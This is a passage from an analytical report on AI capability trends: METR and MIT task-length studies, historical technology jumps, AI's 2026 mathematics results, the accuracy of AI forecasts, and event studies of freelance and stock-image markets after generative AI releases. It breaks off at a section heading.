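Suppose a new model can do tasks ten times as long as the old one could, with the same chance of success. The table shows how its success rate on tasks of a fixed length changes, depending on the slope of the curve. The first slope comes from the study. Mertens and colleagues calculated the second from METR's data on software tasks, and the third is an invented extreme. All three curves start at 62% for a 100-minute task.

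| Task length | Slope −0.27 | Slope −1.08 | Slope −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% → 73% | 83% → 93% | Nearly 100% before and after |
| 100 minutes | 62% → 68% | 62% → 83% | 62% → nearly 100% |
| 1,000 minutes | 55% → 62% | 35% → 62% | 1% → 62% |

On the flat curve, the success rate rises by about 6 percentage points at every task length, so everybody notices a small improvement. The steepest curve produces the "crashing wave" pattern. People with 10-minute tasks notice nothing, because the old model already did them almost perfectly, while people with 1,000-minute tasks find that a tool that almost never worked now succeeds more than half the time.

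How sudden a change is depends as much on the pace of progress as on the slope, because the improvement in the table could take a month or ten years.

### From 60% to 70%

In the second quarter of 2024, the best models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. By the third quarter of 2025, the figure was above 70%. Newer models were better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, while larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

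To measure the pace, Mertens and colleagues added the release date to the formula and fitted it to the best models of each period:

log-odds of success = 0.44 − 0.31 × log₁₀(time) + 0.41 × (years since January 2023)

Separate estimates for each quarter were less precise but followed a similar path. On this measure, success rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

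The researchers also calculated that the length of task a model could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This describes the same trend as the gain of ten percentage points in about fifteen months. Success rates fell so slowly as tasks got longer that raising success from 60% to 70% is equivalent to keeping it at 60% while the tasks get 27 times longer. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the change in success rates because, when success barely depends on task length, even a trivial improvement gives a very short doubling time. Users who need high reliability also saw less progress than the doubling time suggests. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length never exceeded about five minutes.

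If the trend continues, most tasks in the study will have a success rate of 88% to 97% by 2030. The projection is 85% to 96% for answers at least as good as an average worker's. The researchers call this an upper bound, because the cost of computing power, physical limits on chips and a possible slowdown in better training methods could hold progress back. By the formula above, a 90-minute task would succeed about 94% of the time at the start of 2030 if the trend continues. If the pace had halved after the third quarter of 2025, the task would succeed about 86% of the time and fail more than twice as often.

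An earlier version of the study, from April, had projected 80% to 95% by 2029, according to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026). *Rising Tides*, an essay on that version, praises the study's methods but objects to coverage that interpreted it as predicting general automation. It notes that the researchers thought near-perfect performance could be years away and that jobs with little tolerance for error might be hard to automate widely. Even 97% accuracy may be too low for such jobs if nobody can tell which answers are wrong.

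### METR's task lengths

METR also plots success against human time, but mainly for software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its method. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, which is usually several times less.

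METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent with access to tools then tries each task six times, and software scores the results. METR fits a curve to the scores and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The version METR used in early 2026 had 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, reports that METR had no reliable human times for 29% of these tasks and used experts' figures instead.

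GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5 had one of 2 hours 17 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the model that Willison credited with making coding agents reliable. Growth was fast but fairly steady. Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, without any very large jumps.

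The next step looked larger. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. If horizons double every four months, that increase is roughly five months of progress, so by the AI Impacts formula the model was nearly three months ahead of trend. But Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the 7.5 hours or so expected from a model exactly on trend, so METR's data cannot show whether there was a jump. The estimate was so uncertain because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May 2026, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

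On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. A working week is close to 40 hours, but the comparison is loose because METR has since added much longer tasks.

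The update also tested the models on work that depends on judgement, and they did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems by checking its answers automatically, but they can't automatically check whether a research idea is good.

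METR's trend is more reliable than its individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human completion times, as large as the differences between individual people, could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

The tasks themselves can also make the horizon appear to jump. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than its 2-minute ones, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. A slight improvement in a model can therefore raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Raising it another tenfold, to 5 hours, requires a much larger improvement.

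### Comparing the pace

Mertens and colleagues consider METR's results closer to a crashing wave because METR's curve is four times as steep as theirs. Combining slope and pace gives a more useful comparison. Multiplying the slope by the number of tenfold increases in task length each year gives the yearly rise in the log-odds of success, which determines how long a single task takes to go from 10% success to 90%.

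| | MIT FutureTech | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Time for task length to double | 2.7 months | About 4 months |
| Slope | −0.31 | −1.08 |
| Yearly rise in log-odds | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| From 10% to 90% success on one task | About 11 years | About 4½ years |

METR's models improved more than twice as fast at a given task, even though their task lengths doubled more slowly. But four and a half years is still gradual, so on these numbers METR's curve is also some way from a crashing wave. The true time may be shorter, because if the slope of −1.08 averages over models of very different ability, it will be flatter than the curve for any one model.

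### Why the two curves differ

Mertens and colleagues tested two simple explanations for the difference in slope and rejected both. METR's set includes tasks that take only seconds, which could make its curve steeper, but leaving out the shortest ones changed the slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. MIT's raters may also have misjudged how long tasks take, and random errors in those estimates would flatten its curve. The typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to produce the whole difference, which the researchers consider implausible, though smaller errors could still explain part of it.

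They think the kind of task is a more likely explanation. In their model, a task succeeds only if the AI gets through a series of connected steps without a fatal mistake. The curve is steep if longer tasks have many more of these steps. METR chooses tasks with connected steps. It does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a person could split them up. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new problem. A staff handbook might take a manager just as long to write, but a weak section on holidays would not ruin the section on expenses.

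Subject matter cannot explain the whole difference. MIT's computer and mathematical tasks had a slope of −0.29, almost the same as the overall average and far from METR's −1.08. MIT's tasks cover similar occupations to METR's, but the models only had to write a short answer and didn't have to get any software working.

The selection of examples probably flattened MIT's curve too. Each example had to fit into 150 words and include everything the model needed. If a real task takes a person two days, much of that time may go on finding documents and asking colleagues for information, which GPT-5 had already put into the prompt. The remaining work might be no harder than a one-hour task. The 700-word limit on answers could have steepened the curve if it hurt answers to long tasks most, but 84% of answers were under 600 words. The first screening also removed tasks that GPT-4 rated as unlikely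 to benefit much from AI.

The difference in scoring is another likely cause. METR's software checks whether a program works, while MIT's raters judged answers by reading them. Suppose, for illustration, that raters accept 40% of bad answers and reject 20% of good ones. If the true success rates for tasks of 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes were 83%, 62% and 35%, as on METR's slope, the raters would report 73%, 65% and 54%. A true fall of about 47 points would appear as a fall of 19, close to the 13-point fall in the MIT study. Mertens and colleagues doubt that such errors biased their results much. But one person usually rated all the answers to an example, so the ratings give little evidence of how often two experienced workers would agree.

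Human judges can be stricter than software. METR found that its agents did substantially worse when people assessed their work as a whole. A program can pass every automatic check and still be too messy for a colleague to accept. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day's work for an experienced employee. Readers often miss these warnings, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

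### What an average can hide

A flat curve can also mean that length is a poor measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite the MIT study as evidence that the time a task takes a person is a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of work. On a common measure of fit, where 0 means no predictive value and 1 means perfect prediction, length scored 0.005. Scores for individual yes-or-no ratings are usually low, but this one leaves room for some other feature to separate easy tasks from hard ones. If so, a model could suddenly master every task with that feature, and the curve would still rise evenly because the gains would be spread over tasks of all lengths.

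Sudden changes in individual tasks can also add up to a smooth average. Imagine that models either always succeed or always fail at a given task, and that 8% of tasks switch from failure to success each year. The average would rise by 8 points a year, about as fast as in the study, but people who do those tasks would see the tool suddenly go from always failing to always succeeding. METR's data suggest that real models behave partly like this. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all sets of repeated attempts had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

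The study is better evidence against a jump across a whole field than against one in a single occupation, which would be much harder to see. Newer models improved by similar amounts in all but a few of the 22 job groups. But if an occupation with 20 tasks went from 10% to 90% success in one release, the average over all 6,648 tasks would rise by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The arts and design group also includes sport and media, so a sudden change for illustrators could easily go unnoticed in the group's average.

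The study is also limited for illustrators because the models produced only text. It can't show whether ChatGPT's image generator improved suddenly in March 2025, or whether Suno did in 2024. Task length would probably be a poor measure for such tools anyway, because a generator takes about as long to make a sketch as a detailed painting. When METR tried its method on tasks that involved understanding videos, the time humans needed was only weakly related to the models' success.

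The newest models in the study date from August 2025, three months before Opus 4.5. They also answered from a single prompt, without running code or checking their work. The study therefore tested neither the models nor the way of working that, according to Willison, made coding agents useful.

Gradual progress can still make a tool good enough to use where it wasn't before. For a company that gives AI a 1.5-hour task only when at least two in three answers are usable, the best models became good enough between mid-2024 and late 2025. But Mertens and colleagues measured only what models can do. They note that connecting AI to a firm's own information can be expensive or restricted by regulations, which would delay its use until long after the models are good enough.

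## Past technology jumps and past AI forecasts

The MIT and METR trends cover only a few years, which is too short to show how often a technology makes a very large jump. AI Impacts searched much longer records, including one that starts thousands of years before the pyramids. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at once and clearly broke an earlier trend. It also reports 53 events that were smaller or less certain.

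### How AI Impacts found its cases

The researchers looked for possible jumps using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. For each possible jump, they chose measures with historical data, such as the weight of cotton that one person could process in a day. They measured the size of each jump and judged how clear it was. They ended up with 38 trends, although Grace's post also gives the number as 37. Twelve of the trends contained at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate.

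Many famous inventions did not put progress ten years ahead of its previous trend. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, partly because an earlier drug already worked. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs never made a ten-year jump either.

### What caused the largest jumps

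In 1919 two British airmen, Alcock and Brown, made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. They took about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the record ocean liner. AI Impacts puts the flight 351 years ahead of the trend in how fast military loads could cross the ocean. Planes had been getting faster for sixteen years by then. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could reach about 30 miles an hour, a speed that liners did not average until about 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But no plane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so until 1919, so the transatlantic record reflected all sixteen years of progress at once.

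The first intercontinental missile, which the Soviet Union tested in 1957, was about 500 years ahead of trend for a similar reason. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so any missile that could reach another continent had to far exceed the existing speed record. Grace points out that an observer could have predicted this jump, because rockets were improving faster than planes and anyone could calculate the speed a rocket needed to cross an ocean.

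Other large jumps had different causes. Nuclear weapons used a new source of energy and followed a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Germany built its 1918 Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and the shells reached a height of 25 miles as a side effect. Grace suspects that such a gun had been possible for some time but was not worth building.

Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well it did its job. The 16 trends for product features had an average of 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, including uncertain ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. For an image generator, legible lettering is a feature, while the cost of a picture that a client accepts is closer to a measure of overall value. If image generators follow this pattern, lettering should change suddenly more often than cost.

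Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the record to a level 140 years ahead of trend, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

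### Does the survey give a base rate?

On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were clear jumps of more than a century of progress. A forecaster could treat this as a base rate, the frequency to assume before learning anything about a particular case. But AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the figure is more like a loose upper limit for technology in general. It could be too low for some trends, because the researchers examined only part of those trends' history.

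AI Impacts had verified only about five large jumps when it called their base rate "extremely low". The larger survey later persuaded Grace that jumps are more common than that, though still not very common. She changed her mind partly because the researchers found many jumps in places where they were not looking for them.

The figure is hard to apply to generative AI, even as an upper limit. A jump equal to a century of progress is hard to interpret in a field where the trends are only a few years old, and many AI tests could not show a jump of even ten years. On GenEval, for example, a perfect score for GPT-4o's image generator would have equaled little more than three years of progress. The survey's findings on what causes jumps are therefore more useful here than its percentages. They suggest looking for a fast-improving technology that cannot yet compete because it falls short on a separate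 requirement, such as range for a plane.

### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

Mathematics has a long enough record to apply the AI Impacts measure to AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The count includes solutions by people, so unlike a count of AI solutions alone, it does not start from zero.

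At the earlier rate of fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years, 32 solutions would have taken more than 34 years. They took half a year, which put mathematics at least 33 years ahead of trend. At the pace of the best earlier year, it was 7.5 years ahead. This lower figure assumes that mathematicians could have repeated their best year indefinitely, so a jump of more than ten years is the better reading.

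However, the formula treats the six months as a single step. If the 32 solutions had come evenly, each month would have brought five or six years of progress. After two such months, AI Impacts would normally have switched to a faster trend, so the same results measured monthly look like a sharp change of pace.

### A break, a threshold or a burst?

There were warning signs before these results. In mid-2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that few mathematicians had expected this so soon, and that some who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began to use them. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, called 2025 the year when AI "really started being useful for many different tasks".

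AI then began to solve research problems in mathematics. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Fortune (2026) dates to 1939. OpenAI announced ten more results on 1 August and hundreds in October. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers.

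This sequence resembles the history of transatlantic flight. AI had been improving quickly at mathematics for years, but on easier problems than those in djbinder's list, so the progress was not visible in the count of famous problems solved. Once models could handle arguments of the necessary length and difficulty, they began solving problems on the list much faster than humans had. Proofs are also all-or-nothing tasks, and success on such tasks can rise abruptly.

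The number of attempts contributed a lot to the size of the October release. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 once failures are included.

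At those prices, a company can spend a few weeks trying problems that mathematicians accumulated over decades. The number solved then spikes because the problems that have just become solvable are all solved at around the same time, and it may fall once the more accessible ones run out. Counts also depend on how hard people look for solutions. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from open to solved on one website between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some of them had old solutions that had only just been rediscovered or checked.

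A burst cannot explain everything, since running a model many times achieves little if the model cannot do the mathematics. The AI systems also did not get their results mainly by searching for counterexamples, which can be easier than proving that something always holds. Leech and colleagues found that 21% of the October results were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI solutions and a quarter of human ones over the past decade.

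It is harder to tell whether one particular model also made a real break, because companies announce successes without listing everything they tried. Adamczewski and Bloom set up a fairer test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They chose 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and gave each of five AI systems $300 of computing per problem, with no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none. Two successes in 68 are consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 10%, so the test cannot show that GPT-6 Astra is clearly better than the others. But running it on each new model could show whether the success rate rises gradually or jumps.

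The evidence best fits the view that AI crossed a capability threshold and that mass testing made the jump more dramatic. A forecaster could have predicted this in general terms. But early in 2026, when Epoch AI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt for the hardest problem AI could solve, he still gave olympiad gold as "a pretty good baseline", and the unit distance result came within months.

### What a forecasting tournament got wrong

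In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to make predictions. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, usually on politics and world affairs. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

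| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score it reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score it reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Better language models raise scores on all such tests, so the four errors are not independent, and one underestimate of general progress could have caused them all. The superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes only if the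 outcomes were independent.

Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Forecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about technology in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

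The median forecast was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a simple program that extended the existing trend. This was partly because many of the questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that did not happen.

Earlier contests had shown the same bias. Between 2021 and 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked several groups to predict scores on MATH and other tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both guessed too low, superforecasters by the widest margin. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead reports that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. The first account is more convincing because it distinguishes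 the groups and years and agrees with the 2022 tournament. *The AI Risk Spectrum* quotes Steinhardt as saying only that progress was faster than forecasters expected.

The image bet was an exception to this pattern, since forecasters on both sites expected a winning model too soon. The bet was all-or-nothing, whereas a test score rises with each extra correct answer. People may underestimate how quickly average scores improve but expect models to pass strict tests sooner than they do.

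### Dates for songs, books and theorems

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which AI researchers expected AI to be able to write a bestselling book by 2049. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. The respondents gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to write a song that listeners could not distinguish from a new one by a star such as Taylor Swift.

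These forecasts will be hard to score even after their dates arrive. Tests by Figueiredo and colleagues showed that whether listeners can pick out an AI song may depend on which human song they compare it with. It is harder still for an AI song to pass as the work of a particular star. The 2023 survey also counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to try, so a laboratory might meet the milestone without ever releasing a song.

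The same survey's forecasts about mathematics were much too slow. Researchers gave AI even odds of proving theorems worthy of top journals within 22 years, or by about 2045, and of solving problems like the Millennium Prize problems within 27 years. Those are seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million reward. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved after three years. Alpöge guided the early work, so by a strict standard the proof might not count as AI's alone, but that explains little of the 24-year error.

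If AI achieves a task before the date by which researchers gave it a 50% chance, that alone does not prove the forecast wrong, since they also gave some chance to earlier years. But on the 32 tasks that researchers dated in both 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average. Because a year had also passed, the expected wait shrank by two years. The date moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, whereas revisions to unbiased forecasts should go in each direction about equally often.

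The wording of the question also mattered. Researchers asked to name the year in which AI would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away. Those asked for the probability by given years implied 34 years. Anyone who uses such a date for planning has to allow for a difference that large from wording alone, in addition to any error from gaps in the experts' knowledge.

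### The forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better on a survey about 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model, during that period. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the respondents' combined forecast was about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

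The respondents may have learned from earlier surprises, but they were also a different kind of forecaster. Epoch AI notes that AI Digest found them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and describes them as mostly junior people who expected fast progress. Such a group would have looked accurate in any year when AI moved quickly. They were also forecasting only one year ahead and knew the latest models, which made their task far easier than the three-year forecasts of the 2022 tournament.

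On 13 December 2024, one forecaster writing for Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, registered predictions that proved somewhat too high on test scores and much too low on revenue. People usually expect forecasters to make the opposite errors. In 2026, capability again exceeded careful predictions, at least in software, where Cotra found that forecasts from January looked too cautious by March. The direction of the error can therefore change from year to year. The revenue predictions also show that forecasters can judge capability well and still misjudge how much people will pay for it.

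### Erdil's case against extrapolation

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, the researcher Ege Erdil (2025) accepts that extending trends is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do to some degree, but argues that it doesn't work for tasks that AI cannot do at all, because there is no trend to extend. In those cases, people tend to imagine future AI as a better version of today's. Erdil thinks forecasters should instead ask how hard the task is in itself, given the available computing power and training data.

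In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do. It contained none of the abilities that seemed important by 2025, such as answering questions, programming and generating images. Economists made similar mistakes. In 2013, Frey and Osborne assumed that a computer could do only what a programmer could specify in advance. A few years later, other economists described AI as a machine for making predictions, just before AI systems began producing text and images.

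Erdil starts instead from the human brain, which shows that a system with limited resources can do every task people can. He estimates that a computer could match the brain with about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the learning a person does in childhood and youth with 10²⁴ operations of training. AI companies already have that much computing power and enough data for most tasks, but they lack a learning method as good as the brain's.

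Erdil estimates when they might find one by taking evolution's search, at 10⁴⁵ operations, as an upper limit. People had already used perhaps 10³⁰ by 2025. If each tenfold increase between these numbers is equally likely to be enough, and that total grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is 3 in 15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is significantly above 10% because companies can make up for a worse method with more computing power. The estimate depends mostly on the assumption that each tenfold increase is equally likely to be enough, which nothing in the history of AI confirms.

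The approach is more persuasive about the order in which abilities will arrive. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving but almost no time to refine scientific reasoning, so people are probably inefficient at it. That should make it easier for AI to catch up in science than in physical work. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected the opposite order, with AI able to install the wiring in a new house in 17 years, five years before it could prove publishable theorems. Erdil published his argument in March 2025, before the olympiad results, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 strongly support it.

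The rest of the record fits his division of the problem. Extending the trend closely predicted GPT-4o's GenEval score, and no group in the 2022 tournament beat that method overall. Most of these forecasts were of quantities with past data. The method could not help with famous open problems, where AI's score stayed at zero and then suddenly rose.

But people can misjudge inherent difficulty as badly as they misread trends. Vitor was reasoning from inherent difficulty when he called the errors in DALL-E 2's pictures "AI-complete", and he lost the bet because a model without general intelligence fixed them in time. Erdil's version has the advantage of relying on data and computing power, which an outsider can partly measure. In 2022 it would have favoured Alexander's side of the bet, because billions of captioned pictures were available for training image generators. But he could not have used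 it to predict whether the raven with the key would come in 2023 or 2025.

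## Freelance and stock-image markets after new releases

Even if forecasters could not predict the date of a release, economists can use it afterwards to study its effects. If clients and workers did not expect the release, they could not adjust early, so a sudden change in their business just after it was probably caused by it. Most of this research covers the first wave of generative tools: the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, released in 2022, and the original ChatGPT. No published study appears to isolate the effect of ChatGPT's March 2025 image generator.

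### How an event study works

An event study compares outcomes before and after a dated event, usually between people whose work is exposed to it and people whose work is less exposed. The most common version, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose the writers on a platform go from 100 jobs a month to 80 after a chatbot comes out, while the bookkeepers go from 100 to 90. The bookkeepers' loss suggests that 10 of the 20 jobs the writers lost would have gone anyway, so the estimated effect of the chatbot is a loss of 10 jobs a month. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. Researchers check whether the two groups' job counts rose and fell together before the release, which can support this assumption but can't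 prove it.

Freelance platforms suit the method because clients there can react quickly. A client who needs one product description, for example, can choose not to post the job. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out that ordinary employment contracts change slowly and cover a mixture of tasks, so early effects may not appear in employment statistics.

The comparison can go wrong in several ways. People may anticipate the event and change their behaviour early, which distorts the "before" figure. Another shock may hit one group around the same time, such as a slump in building that affects architects but not translators. Workers may also change field. If writers who have lost work start bidding for bookkeeping jobs, established bookkeepers lose work too, and the comparison understates the damage. Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2026) found in *Worker Repositioning and Technological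 Change* that after ChatGPT's release, exposed freelancers moved away from their previous fields and towards higher-value contracts, although their specialised skills limited how far they could move.

Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, studied a leading Chinese platform for commissioning art after an advanced image generator was leaked. The generator made anime-style pictures much cheaper to produce than other kinds, so they could compare anime with other genres. Because the leak was unexpected, artists and buyers had little chance to adjust beforehand.

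### Writing and images after the first releases

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared those offering writing, editing and proofreading with those in less affected occupations. After ChatGPT came out, the first group got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. The average freelancer in the data made around $200 a month on the platform, so the loss was roughly $10.

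Hui and colleagues then repeated the test for DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, using freelancers in design, image editing and art as the exposed group. Jobs fell by 2.1% and earnings by 5.2%. The results for writers and designers support each other, because an unrelated shock to writers in late 2022 could not explain a similar loss among designers several months earlier. But the data include only profiles still active in April 2023, so anyone who had given up and closed an account is missing.

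Hui and colleagues describe ChatGPT's release as a shock to the "salience and accessibility" of generative AI. Their estimates therefore include the effects of publicity and free access and don't measure how much the technology itself had improved.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted the jobs that clients posted on a leading platform rather than the jobs that freelancers got. The sample covered 1.4 million posts between July 2021 and July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen 21% relative to posts for work that needs more manual skill. Posts for image creation fell 17% after the image generators came out, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports double-digit falls in both graphic design and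 3D modelling.

A fall of about 20% in posts is hard to reconcile with a fall of 2% in jobs. Some posts never lead to a hire, and clients who were less serious about hiring may have been the first to try a chatbot instead. Hui's data also end five months after ChatGPT's release and exclude freelancers who quit. The two teams used different comparison groups, which could also contribute to the gap.

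The evidence on images is less consistent than the evidence on writing. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) notes that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, found no such fall in image work, perhaps because the tools were still too limited. If Hui and Demirci are right, people began losing work to image generators well before the tools were reliable. DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts in Alexander's bet, but a client who only wanted an attractive picture for a blog post did not need every detail to match the prompt.

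### A stock-image site that admitted AI pictures

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a change in access rather than a new model. In December 2022 a large stock-image site announced that artists could sell AI-generated pictures if they labelled them. The rule took effect six months later. For legal reasons the site barred AI-generated pictures of real brands, so Goldberg and Lam, who treated each search term as a market, could compare 1,446 markets open to AI, such as "tennis ball", with 395 that were not, such as "Starbucks".

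The Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026) gives updated results from the same research. The 2025 percentages in the table are converted from Goldberg and Lam's regression estimates. All changes are relative to the branded markets.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
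| Active artists not using AI | −22% | −29% |
| Sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The effects go in the same direction in both versions, but their sizes depend on the method. Sales grew overall, while artists who did not use AI lost roughly 30% of their sales. The sales figures are approximate because the researchers could see only whether an image had ever sold, not how many times.

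Anticipation made the new rule's effect harder to measure. In the six months between the announcement and the rule, artists uploaded about 14% fewer images made without AI, although the site did not yet accept AI images. Using those six months as the baseline would have put the later fall at about 7% instead of 20%.

Artists could also switch subjects. If a photographer switched from tennis balls to branded shoes, output would fall in one group and rise in the other, and the estimate would count the same person twice. Goldberg and Lam got largely the same results with a comparison group of less similar images, where such switching should be rarer.

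Artists cut their output of non-AI images somewhat less where the site's rules made AI harder to use. The site requires a signed release from any person shown in a picture, which is awkward when a generated face might resemble someone real. Output of non-AI images fell by about 17% in markets that were mainly pictures of people and by about 23% in the others.

### The turning-point model

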